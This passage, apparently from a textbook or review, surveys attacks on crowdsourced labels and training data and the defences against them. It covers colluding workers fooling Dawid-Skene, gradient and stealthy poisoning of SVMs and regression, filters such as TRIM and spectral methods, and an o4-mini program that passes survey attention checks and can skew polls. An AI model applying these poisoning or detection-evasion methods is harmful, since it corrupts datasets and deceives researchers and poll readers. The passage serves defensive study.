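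A requester without gold questions can score workers by how often they agree with the majority. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, had eight MTurk workers label each of several thousand Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. In test batches, 79.8% of labels matched the majority for their post. Agreement was only 74.6% and 71.0% in the first two full batches, even though every worker had an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier jobs. A few busy workers were labelling posts without reading them. Rizoiu and colleagues flagged everyone who agreed with the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time and had the affected posts relabelled. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

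These numbers measure agreement, which is bound to rise when a requester replaces the people who disagree. The threshold was also so low that someone picking one of three labels at random would usually pass, since they would match the majority a third of the time on average. For later batches, Rizoiu and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and 50% agreement, which excludes most random guessers. But "neither" was the majority label for 78% of the posts in the final dataset, so a worker who always chose it would have passed without reading the posts. A careful worker who recognises pro-Brexit posts (4.5% of the total) also gets a lower agreement score whenever the majority mislabels one.

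All these checks require a record of who gave which label, but many finished datasets contain only one label per item. For these, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) developed *Confident Learning*, which compares the labels with a model's predictions. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no label is checked by a model trained on it. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives that class for items labelled with it. Suppose photographs labelled "dog" get an average of 0.7 for "dog". If a photograph labelled "cat" gets 0.8 for "dog" and stays below the threshold for "cat", the procedure counts it as a probable dog and flags the label.

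Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method in 2021 to the test sets of ten widely used datasets and had crowd workers review the items it flagged. The reviewers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The method is a good way to choose items for review, but a developer who deletes everything it flags will also lose many correctly labelled items. The method also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's class. An attacker can violate this assumption by mislabelling many similar items in the same way. The model then learns the false label from some of them and predicts it for the rest, so the label and prediction agree.

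### When workers collude

Majority voting tolerates random answers much better than coordinated ones. Suppose six honest workers, each right 80% of the time, answer a yes/no question together with four others. On average, the honest workers give 4.8 right answers and 1.2 wrong ones. If the other four guess at random, they add an average of two to each side, and right answers outnumber wrong ones by 6.8 to 3.2. If they collude on the wrong answer, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 5.2 to 4.8. The right answer then gets a majority only if all six honest workers choose it, which happens 26% of the time.

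The Dawid-Skene model might seem to solve this by finding out who is unreliable, but it can make matters worse. Suppose the four colluders toss one coin per question and all give the answer it picks, so that they are right half the time. In step 1, four identical votes usually decide the majority. When the model compares the workers with these provisional labels, the colluders appear to be right 77% of the time and the honest workers only 70%. The colluders therefore get more weight in the next round, and the labels move still closer to their answers. If the model commits to the likelier label in each round, the estimates develop like this:

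| | True accuracy | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colluder | 50% | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Each honest worker | 80% | 70% | 63% | 50% |

By the third estimate, the labels are identical to the colluders' coin tosses. This happens because the method assumes that workers make errors independently. If four people worked independently and always agreed, the best explanation would be that they all knew the correct labels.

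Ueda and colleagues tested this kind of collusion by adding simulated workers who all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each question. As they added more of these workers, the accuracy of majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and GLAD fell significantly on all four datasets. It consistently helped to give less weight to workers who answered many questions. However, the simulated colluders answered every question, which real workers seldom do. An attacker who knew about this correction could spread the same answers over more accounts, each with an ordinary workload.

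Colluders do even better if they are honest most of the time. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed an attack like this on the Dawid-Skene model in *Attack under Disguise*. The malicious workers agree with the honest ones where they have no chance of changing the result, which raises their estimated reliability, and lie where they can change it. Four colluders who appear to be right 95% of the time have a log-odds weight of 2.9 each, or 11.8 together. Six honest workers at 80% have 8.3 together, so the colluders can outvote them even when all six agree. An agreement filter won't catch the colluders, since they agree with the majority more often than honest workers do.

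The same weakness affects systems that collect numbers, such as temperatures or ratings. These often weight each worker by how close their earlier values came to the consensus. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker chooses the malicious workers' values to move the final estimates as far as possible. One test used a dataset in which 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents. Malicious workers making up 10% of the total, about four people, could substantially distort the results.

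Gold questions work even when most workers are corrupt, because the requester supplies the answers, but only as long as workers can't recognise them. Checco and colleagues built a tool that recognises them by how often they appear. Requesters give each real task to a few workers but reuse a small stock of gold questions many times. A browser plug-in turns every question a worker sees into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which groups similar fingerprints and flags those that appear unusually often. Slight changes in wording don't defeat the tool, because similar questions have similar fingerprints.

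Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of two real jobs to see what workers could have gained by answering only the flagged questions carefully. In the larger job, with 230 workers and 76,183 answers, 4.3% of the questions were gold. After an initial period, the workers would have saved about half their time and lost 4% in accuracy on the gold questions, while staying above the 70% threshold. The requester would have received careless answers to many of the real questions without noticing a problem.

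This simulation assumed that every worker took part. If only 10% do, the server receives too few repeats, and the time saved is negligible. Using more gold questions also makes them harder to recognise. In a mathematical model of a 2,000-task job where each worker completes 30 tasks, the chance of recognising a gold question a quarter of the way through fell below 20% once gold made up more than 16% of the questions. Real workers given the tool by Checco and colleagues behaved better than the simulated ones. They spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

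Some platforms look at workers' behaviour instead of their answers. In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied people paid to spread spam on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Classifiers trained on the accounts' behaviour identified these workers with 95% to 99% accuracy. They became much less reliable when the workers changed the behaviour the classifiers relied on, or when the operators of the spam marketplaces tampered with the training data.

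### What defences against colluders assume

Suppose the four colluders answer every yes/no question wrongly, and both answers are equally common. The data fit two explanations equally well. Either the four are always wrong and the other six are right 80% of the time, or the four are always right and the other six are right 20% of the time. We cannot tell which is true from the answers alone, so every defence has to add an assumption.

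The usual one is that most workers are honest. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, combine it with the pattern of agreement between pairs of workers. If two honest workers have accuracies p and q on yes/no questions and err independently, they agree more often than they disagree by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For two workers at 80% this is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they agree on 68% of the questions. One number per worker therefore determines all the agreement rates between honest workers, which makes colluders stand out. The four coin-tossers above agree with each other 100% of the time and with the honest workers 50% of the time. The algorithm discards extreme values as it fits each worker's number, so a few corrupted entries cannot shift the fit very far.

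*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses agreement rates in a similar way but does not require an honest majority. Its method divides the workers into two groups by checking which agreement rates fit the Dawid-Skene model. The requester then needs only one trusted worker to identify the honest group. In principle, the method works with any number of adversaries if there are more than K² honest workers, where K is the number of possible answers, so five are enough for yes/no questions. It also assumes that the adversaries do not see the honest workers' answers. Colluders who could see them might imitate an honest worker's pattern of agreement.

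A few trusted ratings can replace the honest majority altogether. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider n workers who rate n items. A fraction α of the workers is reliable, possibly less than half, and the rest may do anything. The requester, who rates a few items personally, wants to keep almost all the good items while letting in at most a fraction ε of bad ones. If β is the share of good items, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the requester has to rate about

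1 / (β ε²)

items, and each worker about 1/(β α³ ε⁴). Neither number depends on n, so the requester's effort stays the same for a thousand items or a million. With half the workers reliable, half the items good and ε = 0.1, the requester's share comes to about 200 ratings. Each worker's comes to 160,000, which no requester could buy. The theorem thus shows that a minority of honest workers can be enough in principle, but it is no recipe for an ordinary job.

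A defender with only one question and no record of the workers can still discard extreme answers. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study experts who each report "high" or "low" about an uncertain event, when up to k of them may be adversaries. They proved that, if the error is the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, the best rule in the worst case drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. This result requires the share of adversaries, γ, to stay below a limit set by how informative the honest reports are. The extra error that adversaries can cause grows at most in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ), which is 0.125 when 10% of the experts are adversaries, 2 when 40% are, and grows without bound as the share approaches one half.

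Fang and colleagues tested two defences for numerical ratings. One divides the workers into groups, computes a weighted average within each, and takes the median of these averages, so the attacker has to corrupt about half the groups. The other estimates each worker's influence on the results and removes suspicious workers before computing the results. Both substantially reduced the errors that the attacks caused.

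### AI respondents

Attention checks catch people who don't read the question. A typical one hides an instruction such as "choose 'none of the above'" in a long paragraph. Pei and Yue (2022) presented an automated attack on such checks, and more capable language models later made them much easier to pass.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) described a program that completes whole surveys by itself. The program used OpenAI's o4-mini and a general prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received a randomly drawn age, education, income and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers letter by letter with occasional typos.

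Westwood tried 20 attention checks from the research literature 300 times each. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so Mercer's trap questions would probably not have caught it either. Westwood also set tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7% of these. It was less convincing on geography, naming 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered unrealistically high.

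404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the program evaded detection 99.8% of the time, but that figure covers only attention checks. The article also reported that the program costs five cents per survey, while a person typically earns $1.50.

The program could also be used to attack a poll. When it was instructed to favour the Republican Party, the share of its simulated respondents who chose the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while the party affiliations they reported barely changed. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. So few were needed because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of that size amounts to 16 people.

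In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than getting into a commercial survey panel. In a panel, an automated respondent would need an account with a credible history and would have to pass checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys. They also criticised Westwood for withholding the code. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection holds because Westwood's experiments measured how well the program answers questions, and Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would also have to create accounts and have the panel select them.

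The number of AI respondents is uncertain. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of another 400 responses from MTurk. Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures.

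In a trial with known cases, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from four ordinary chatbots and one of Prolific's own agents, 25 from each. This is good evidence that the tool detects crude attacks, but not that it detects adaptive ones. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool because Prolific has not released it.

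Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, recommend combining several checks because each is imperfect but together they make cheating more expensive. A form can include a field that people can't see but that a program reading the page's code may fill in. A program that works from screenshots won't see the field either. For those programs, they propose a picture that resembles a famous optical illusion in which two equal circles look unequal. In their version, the circles really do differ in size. The AI agents they tried mistook it for the illusion and answered that the circles were equal. This kind of trick may stop working as soon as a new model sees better.

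Checks on devices, phone numbers or identity documents do not depend on what a respondent writes, so they should remain useful for longer, though they intrude on privacy and deter some honest participants. They also link a response only to an account, which someone else may have bought. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, including Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs.

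## Computed attacks and the filters that stopped them, from 2011

Each attack described so far exploited a weakness someone had noticed in a particular system. From 2011, researchers instead wrote the learner as a formula and had a computer search for the examples that would harm it most. This worked on many kinds of model, but researchers did not design the early searches to evade filters, and simple filters could remove most of the resulting poison.

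### Poisoning as two-level optimisation

Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise a loss L on the training set. Suppose an attacker can add a set of poisoned examples P to the clean data D, and has a separate sample V of ordinary examples on which the trained model should do badly. The attacker's problem is then to

choose P to maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

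Researchers call this a bilevel, or two-level, problem because the attacker's search contains the defender's training. The poison affects the attacker's goal only through θ*, since it does not appear in V, so the attacker has to train a model to find out how well a given P works. Attackers cannot try every possible P, so practical attacks start from a guess and improve it in small steps.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this for the support vector machine (SVM), a popular classifier at the time. A linear SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Training looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip between the two classes. It penalises examples that fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of it by the hinge loss:

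max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

An example well inside its own class has a loss of zero, and removing it would not move the boundary. Only the support vectors, which lie on their own class's edge of the strip or on the wrong side of that edge, determine where the boundary lies. A mislabelled example deep inside the other class is therefore a support vector with a large loss.

To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the loss on V changes when the poison moves a little. Biggio and colleagues showed that the trained boundary shifts smoothly with the poison as long as the same examples remain support vectors, and derived a formula for the shift. The attack then goes as follows:

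1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Retrain the SVM with this poison included.
3. Compute the direction in which moving the poison raises the loss on V fastest, and move it a small step that way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.

They tested it on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits, with SVMs that told 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show, adding a single poisoned image to 100 clean ones (ε = 1%) raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the mislabelled image did before the attack altered it. The alterations were visible. For instance, the lower part of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, though results varied a lot between runs. With only 100 images of 784 pixels each, the data leave the boundary poorly determined,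 so one image can shift it much more than it would among thousands.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Some attackers, such as dishonest crowd workers, control the labels but not the inputs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had studied such attackers a year earlier in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), they found that well-chosen label flips could harm even SVMs trained to tolerate wrong labels. The survey also notes that flipped labels leave no strange-looking inputs for a reviewer to notice.

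Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem with a fixed budget. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) restates the method. For each example, the attack compares the original classifier's loss if the label stays, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with its loss if the label flips, max(0, 1 + y·f(x)). A flip raises the loss from 0 to 4 for an example far inside its class, with y·f(x) = 3, but only from 0.8 to 1.2 for one near the boundary, with y·f(x) = 0.2. Flips far from the boundary therefore increase the original classifier's loss the most. The attack also looks for flips that a new SVM can fit well, so that training moves the boundary instead of treating the flips as noise. Xiao and colleagues found that the attack significantly degraded the SVM's performance.

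### Poison at the edge of the data

For a linear model, f(x) grows without limit as x moves outwards, and so does the loss on a mislabelled example. An attack that only maximises damage therefore places its poison as far out as it can. In an artificial test with two features, Biggio and colleagues had to confine the poison to a box around the data, and it ended up in a corner. Every corner was at least six standard deviations from the centre of either class.

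A filter should find such points easily. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested this with a defender who has some trusted, labelled data. In the simplest version, an example's score is its distance to the nearest of 20 trusted examples. The defender sets a threshold for each class so that 99% of the trusted examples pass, and drops every new example with a higher score. The attack was a gradient attack like the one above, against a linear classifier that knew nothing of the poison. One dataset was Spambase, a collection of emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words and characters, and the other was the 1s and 7s from MNIST. Average error rates were:

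| | No poison | ε = 5% | ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no filter | 11.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Spambase, filter | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, no filter | 3.7% | 8.7% | 39.1% |
| MNIST, filter | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The filter barely reduced accuracy on clean data. It prevented nearly all the damage on Spambase and most of it on MNIST, where the error still nearly doubled. Other distance scores did about as well. Local outlier factor compares the density of the data around an example with the density around its neighbours. It was the best of five scores on Spambase but the worst on MNIST, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

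For MNIST, the defender had 800 trusted images, as many as there were clean images in the training set. A classifier trained on the trusted images alone would have had an error rate of about 3.7%, lower than that of the classifier trained on the filtered data. The test shows that distance can reveal this kind of poison, but the filter would benefit a defender only if it worked with a much smaller trusted set.

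The filter also did worse against a simpler attack. When Paudice and colleagues flipped randomly chosen labels in Spambase at ε = 20%, the filter reduced the error from 18.0% to 14.9%. Random flips did less damage than the gradient attack when there was no filter, but they did more damage when there was one because the flipped examples stayed closer to the genuine examples of their new class.

### Relabelling by neighbours

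A defence against flipped labels can correct the labels instead of dropping the examples. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If at least a share η of these neighbours have the same label, the example gets that label.

They tested this against a greedy attack, which tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most harmful flip and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 training runs, whereas testing every combination would take about 5 × 10²⁰. Twenty flips multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 on Spambase and 6.0 on MNIST. With η = 0.5, relabelling brought the error back to about its original level on the first two datasets and left it very slightly higher on MNIST.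 The defender chose k using 100 trusted examples, again as many as in the training set.

The rule also changes correct labels, mainly where the classes overlap. If 30% of the examples in a region belong to class A and 70% to class B, most of the A's have mostly B neighbours and are relabelled as B. Paudice and colleagues don't report how many correct labels were changed. They expected these errors to affect both classes about equally, and without an attack the relabelling only slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy. A rare class scattered among a common one would probably lose a larger share of its correct labels. Raising η protects more correct labels but leaves more of the attacker's flips in place.

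An attacker who knows the rule can use it to spread false labels. Suppose ten examples of one class lie close together and the attacker flips the labels of six. With k = 9, each of the four unflipped examples has six flipped neighbours and three unflipped ones, so the rule gives it the false label. Each flipped example has five flipped neighbours and four unflipped ones, so it keeps its false label, and all ten end up mislabelled. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips like these, and attackers who try to avoid detection, to future work.

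The gradient attack in the filter test had the same limitation, because nothing in its objective discouraged poison far from the clean data. Both tests therefore covered only crude attacks. They did not show how much damage poison could do if it got past a filter, which Koh and colleagues studied later the same year.

### Trimming a regression model

Regression models predict a number, such as a price or a dose, so an attacker can choose how wrong a label is as well as which examples to mislabel. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) extended the gradient attack to adjust each poisoned example's inputs and label together. In a test on doses of the blood thinner warfarin where poisoned examples made up 20% of the training set, the attack changed the predicted dose by 139% or more for half the patients.

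Their defence, TRIM, uses the model itself as the filter. For n clean and p poisoned examples, it works like this:

1. Fit the model to n examples chosen at random.
2. Compute the model's error on every example and keep the n examples with the smallest errors.
3. Refit the model to those examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops falling.

On three datasets and two common kinds of linear regression, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of its level without poison, or below it. Older methods did much worse. Huber regression counts large errors in proportion to their size rather than their square, which should reduce the pull of outliers, but with ridge regression, the Huber method made the error 3.28 times as large as with no defence. RONI, the spam defence that tests each example's effect separately, increased the error by 18%, because no single poisoned example did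 enough harm to stand out.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee, which for ordinary least squares follows from a short argument. Write ε for p/n and M for the mean squared error of the model trained on clean data only. The best possible choice of n examples has a total squared error of at most nM, because choosing exactly the clean examples would achieve that. At most εn of the chosen examples are poison, so at least (1 − ε)n are clean, and the mean squared error on these is at most

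M / (1 − ε)

With ε = 20%, that is 1.25 times M. The theorem needs no assumptions about the poison, but it applies only to the best choice of examples, and TRIM may stop at a worse one. The theorem also excludes up to εn clean examples, on which the model may be badly wrong.

TRIM also needs p as an input. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with different estimates of p. The error rose when the estimate was too low, because some poison stayed in, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean data. They proposed a version that searches for the right p.

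Their own attack moves labels near one end of the permitted range to the other end. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, it increased the typical dosing error by 29%. That share is realistic, since the dataset came from 59 contributors who supplied 1.7% each on average. The attack barely affected Huber regression, whose error rose from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression's loss limits the influence of an extreme label but not of an extreme input, which may explain why the method failed in the tests by Jagielski and colleagues.

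### Poison with ordinary errors

TRIM relies on poisoned examples having larger errors than clean ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that violates this assumption. Their attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and its loss, but not the defence. The attacker maximises

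α × (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

With α = 1 the attack ignores detection, and with α = 0.1 it puts most weight on avoiding it. Let r be the distance between a poison's label and the clean model's prediction, and σ the typical size of that distance for clean data. For a single poison, the detection risk is proportional to (r² − σ²)², which is zero when r equals σ and grows quickly as r rises above it. The researchers also rescale the two terms so that the larger one doesn't dominate.

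The attack does not need to be tailored to a particular defence because many defences check for the same thing. TRIM drops examples with large errors, and SEVER, a filter from robust statistics, removes those with an unusual influence on the model's parameters. Poison with ordinary errors tends to pass both. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that an attacker often does not know the defence, and that the exact set of examples a filter accepts can be too complicated to optimise over. Their attack therefore falls between a crude attack and an adaptive one.

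They tested TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression on four datasets, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training set. Without a defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage than the unconstrained one. But at α = 0.1, most defences increased the model's error compared with using none. The pattern was similar for small neural networks, where the defences generally did even worse.

A filter can increase the error even when it drops the right number of examples. Suppose the data are 70 clean values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and 30 poisons at 1.5, and the model is a plain average. The average of all 100 is 0.45. The poisons lie 1.05 from it, while about 24 clean values lie farther away, most of them on the low side. If TRIM starts from this average and drops the 30 values farthest from it, it removes those 24 and only six poisons, and the average rises to about 0.7. In the next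 round it keeps all the poisons and drops 30 clean values. The average settles near 1.0, more than twice as far from the true mean as without a filter. This is consistent with TRIM's guarantee, which covers only 40 of the 70 clean values at such a high poisoning budget.

The 2026 tests probably exaggerate the problem when little of the data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and SEVER to drop 40% of the training set regardless of how much was poisoned. When only 10% is poisoned, even a perfect filter with that quota discards a third of the clean data. But the quota doesn't explain all of the poor results, because Huber regression drops nothing and still did poorly on three of the four datasets. In an artificial example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still began to miss some when they reached about 24% of the data.

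Their own defence, BayesClean, needs no quota. It fits a model that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, and drops examples that lie too far outside that margin. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the margin, so the filter becomes less strict instead of throwing out more clean examples. BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the training set. DUTI, which uses a small trusted set, also did well except on a dataset of Boston house prices. BayesClean was tested against the same attacks as before, so it has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it sets its margin.

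## Robust statistics and what they guarantee, from 2016

TRIM's guarantee depends on finding the best subset of the training examples, which TRIM may fail to do. Statisticians had met a similar obstacle decades earlier. They had estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong, but the good ones took far too long to compute for data with many features. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists solved this problem for the basic task of estimating an average. Their filters run on an ordinary computer and have a proven limit on the error that any attack within the budget can cause.

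### Contamination and breakdown

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964:

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

In Huber's model, each data point comes from the clean distribution X with probability 1 − ε, and from N, a distribution the attacker chooses, with probability ε. The poisoned share of all the data is therefore ε. The attacker can only add points, and chooses N without seeing the clean ones. In their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) assume a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole sample and can replace any fraction ε of its points.

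An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. The mean's breakdown point is practically zero, because a single bad point can shift it by any amount. The median breaks down only when half the data are bad. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, and it breaks down once the bad data exceed that share. The table compares the three on normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. Its last column shows how much more data each estimate needs to be as precise as the mean when there is no poison.

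| | Breakdown point | Largest shift from 3% poison | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | unlimited | none |
| Median | 50% | 0.04 | 57% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 5% | 0.06 | 3% |

A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage but not serious damage. With 40% poison, the median can move by almost a full standard deviation.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1988 that some damage to classifiers is unavoidable. If two possible rules disagree on only one input, an attacker can send that input with the wrong label as often as it appears in the clean data with the right one. The training data then look the same whichever rule is correct. An attacker who supplies a share β of the data can do this if the input makes up no more than β/(1 − β) of the clean data. No learner can therefore guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β), which is 3.1% for β = 3%.

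### Poison among 10,000 features

Suppose the clean data have 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so nearly every clean point lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, give or take 2. The attacker gives each poisoned point the value 1 in every feature. These points also lie 100 from the centre, and none of their features is unusual by itself. If they make up 3% of the data, they move the average by 0.03 in every feature, for a total shift of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 in a direction where the clean data have a standard deviation of 1.

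A distance filter that drops the farthest 5% of points would drop only clean points here. The average has moved towards the poisoned points, so they now lie 97 from it, while the clean points still lie about 100 from it.

Using each feature's median instead of its mean does not help either. Each median moves by about 0.039, which adds up to a shift of 3.9, more than that of the mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has a similar weakness. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the error of both can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of features.

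John Tukey's version of the median avoids this growth by considering the data from every direction, but computing it is intractable in general. In 1997, Huber complained that the robust methods available then seemed impractical even for a table of about 2,000 rows and 50 columns. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes his remark.

### The spectral filter

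The poison in the example is obvious from the right direction. If the defender adds up a point's features and divides by 100, a clean point gives roughly 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a poisoned one gives 100. The difficulty is to find this direction without knowing the attack. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) showed that the variance of the data reveals it. Along any line, the variance is

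(1 − ε)V + εW + ε(1 − ε)D²

where V and W are the variances of the clean and the poisoned points along the line, and D is the distance between their averages. In the example, V = 1, W = 0 and D = 100, so the variance is 0.97 + 0 + 291, or about 292. Clean data alone would have a variance of 1 in every direction.

The filter, called spectral because it uses the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, works as follows:

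1. Compute the average of the data and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, return the average.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove points with high scores and go back to step 1.

The threshold in step 4 depends on what the defender knows about the clean data. If the defender knows they are normally distributed, the filter can cut where it finds many more extreme points than a normal distribution would produce. If the defender knows only an upper limit on their variance, the filter can draw the threshold at random between zero and the highest score, which makes each point's chance of removal proportional to its score. In the example, each poisoned point scores 97² = 9,409 and the clean points score about 10 on average. The first round removes all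 the poisoned points and, on average, about one clean point in 1,000.

The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned point. If the attacker scatters the poison at distance 100 in random directions, the defender may be unable to tell it from clean data, but its effects on the average largely cancel out. To shift the average by δ, the poisoned points must lie about δ/ε away on the same side, which adds at least about δ²/ε to the variance. An attacker who keeps the added variance near 1 can therefore achieve a shift of only

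δ = √ε

or about 0.17 for 3% poison, compared with 3 before.

The attacker can also use decoys, placing a few poisoned points far out on both sides of the centre along a direction other than the harmful one. The decoys make the variance largest in that direction without moving the average, so the filter removes them first and finds the harmful direction in a later round.

In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) independently found a different way to deal with decoys. After removing points far from the centre, their method splits the directions into two halves by variance. In the low-variance half, the poison cannot have moved the average far, so the method accepts the average there. It then repeats this on the other half until one direction remains, where it takes the median. For normal data with equal variance in all directions, the error is of order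 ε√(ln d). With d = 10,000 features, √(ln d) is about 3, whereas √d is 100.

### The error bound and its assumptions

For clean data whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2017 that the filter's estimate lies, with probability 90%, within

C·σ√ε

of the true mean, where C is a constant. The number of features does not appear in the bound. The result holds for all data that meet its conditions, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues, also in 2017, computed bounds for one dataset at a time.

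Under this assumption, no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. Suppose 3% of the values in a sample are 5.8 and the rest are 0. The true mean is 0.17 if the 5.8s are genuine and 0 if they are poison. The clean variance is below 1 in both cases, so any estimate must be off by nearly 0.09 in one of them. The bound improves to order ε√ln(1/ε), or about 0.06 for 3% poison, when the clean data are known to have thin tails, as normal data do, and the same known variance in every direction.

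The theorem also needs the clean points to be independent draws from one distribution, and a sample of around d/ε points, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. In the example that is 333,000. In smaller samples, chance alone produces directions with a large variance. With 10,000 clean points and 10,000 features, the largest variance is about 4 instead of 1, so the defender has to raise the threshold, which also gives the attacker more room. The average itself becomes less precise too. With the same omissions, and at a fixed level of confidence, the error bound in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) for clean data of variance 1 is

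√(d/n) + √ε

With n = 10,000, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.17, so the shortage of data matters more than the poison that gets past the filter.

Whether the filter works at all can depend on its constants. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that a direct implementation of their 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic settings because its thresholds were too cautious. They added a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter removes about as many points as are assumed to be poisoned. With this change, the error on artificial data with 10% poison and 100 to 400 features was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean points. The errors of a simple distance filter and the geometric median grew with the number of features. Each test used at least 100,000 points, as many as the theory requires.

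They also tried a version of the filter for covariances on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed data from some real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and Turkey, who were few in number (four from Turkey). A small group that differs from the rest in a consistent way raises the variance in one direction, just as poison does.

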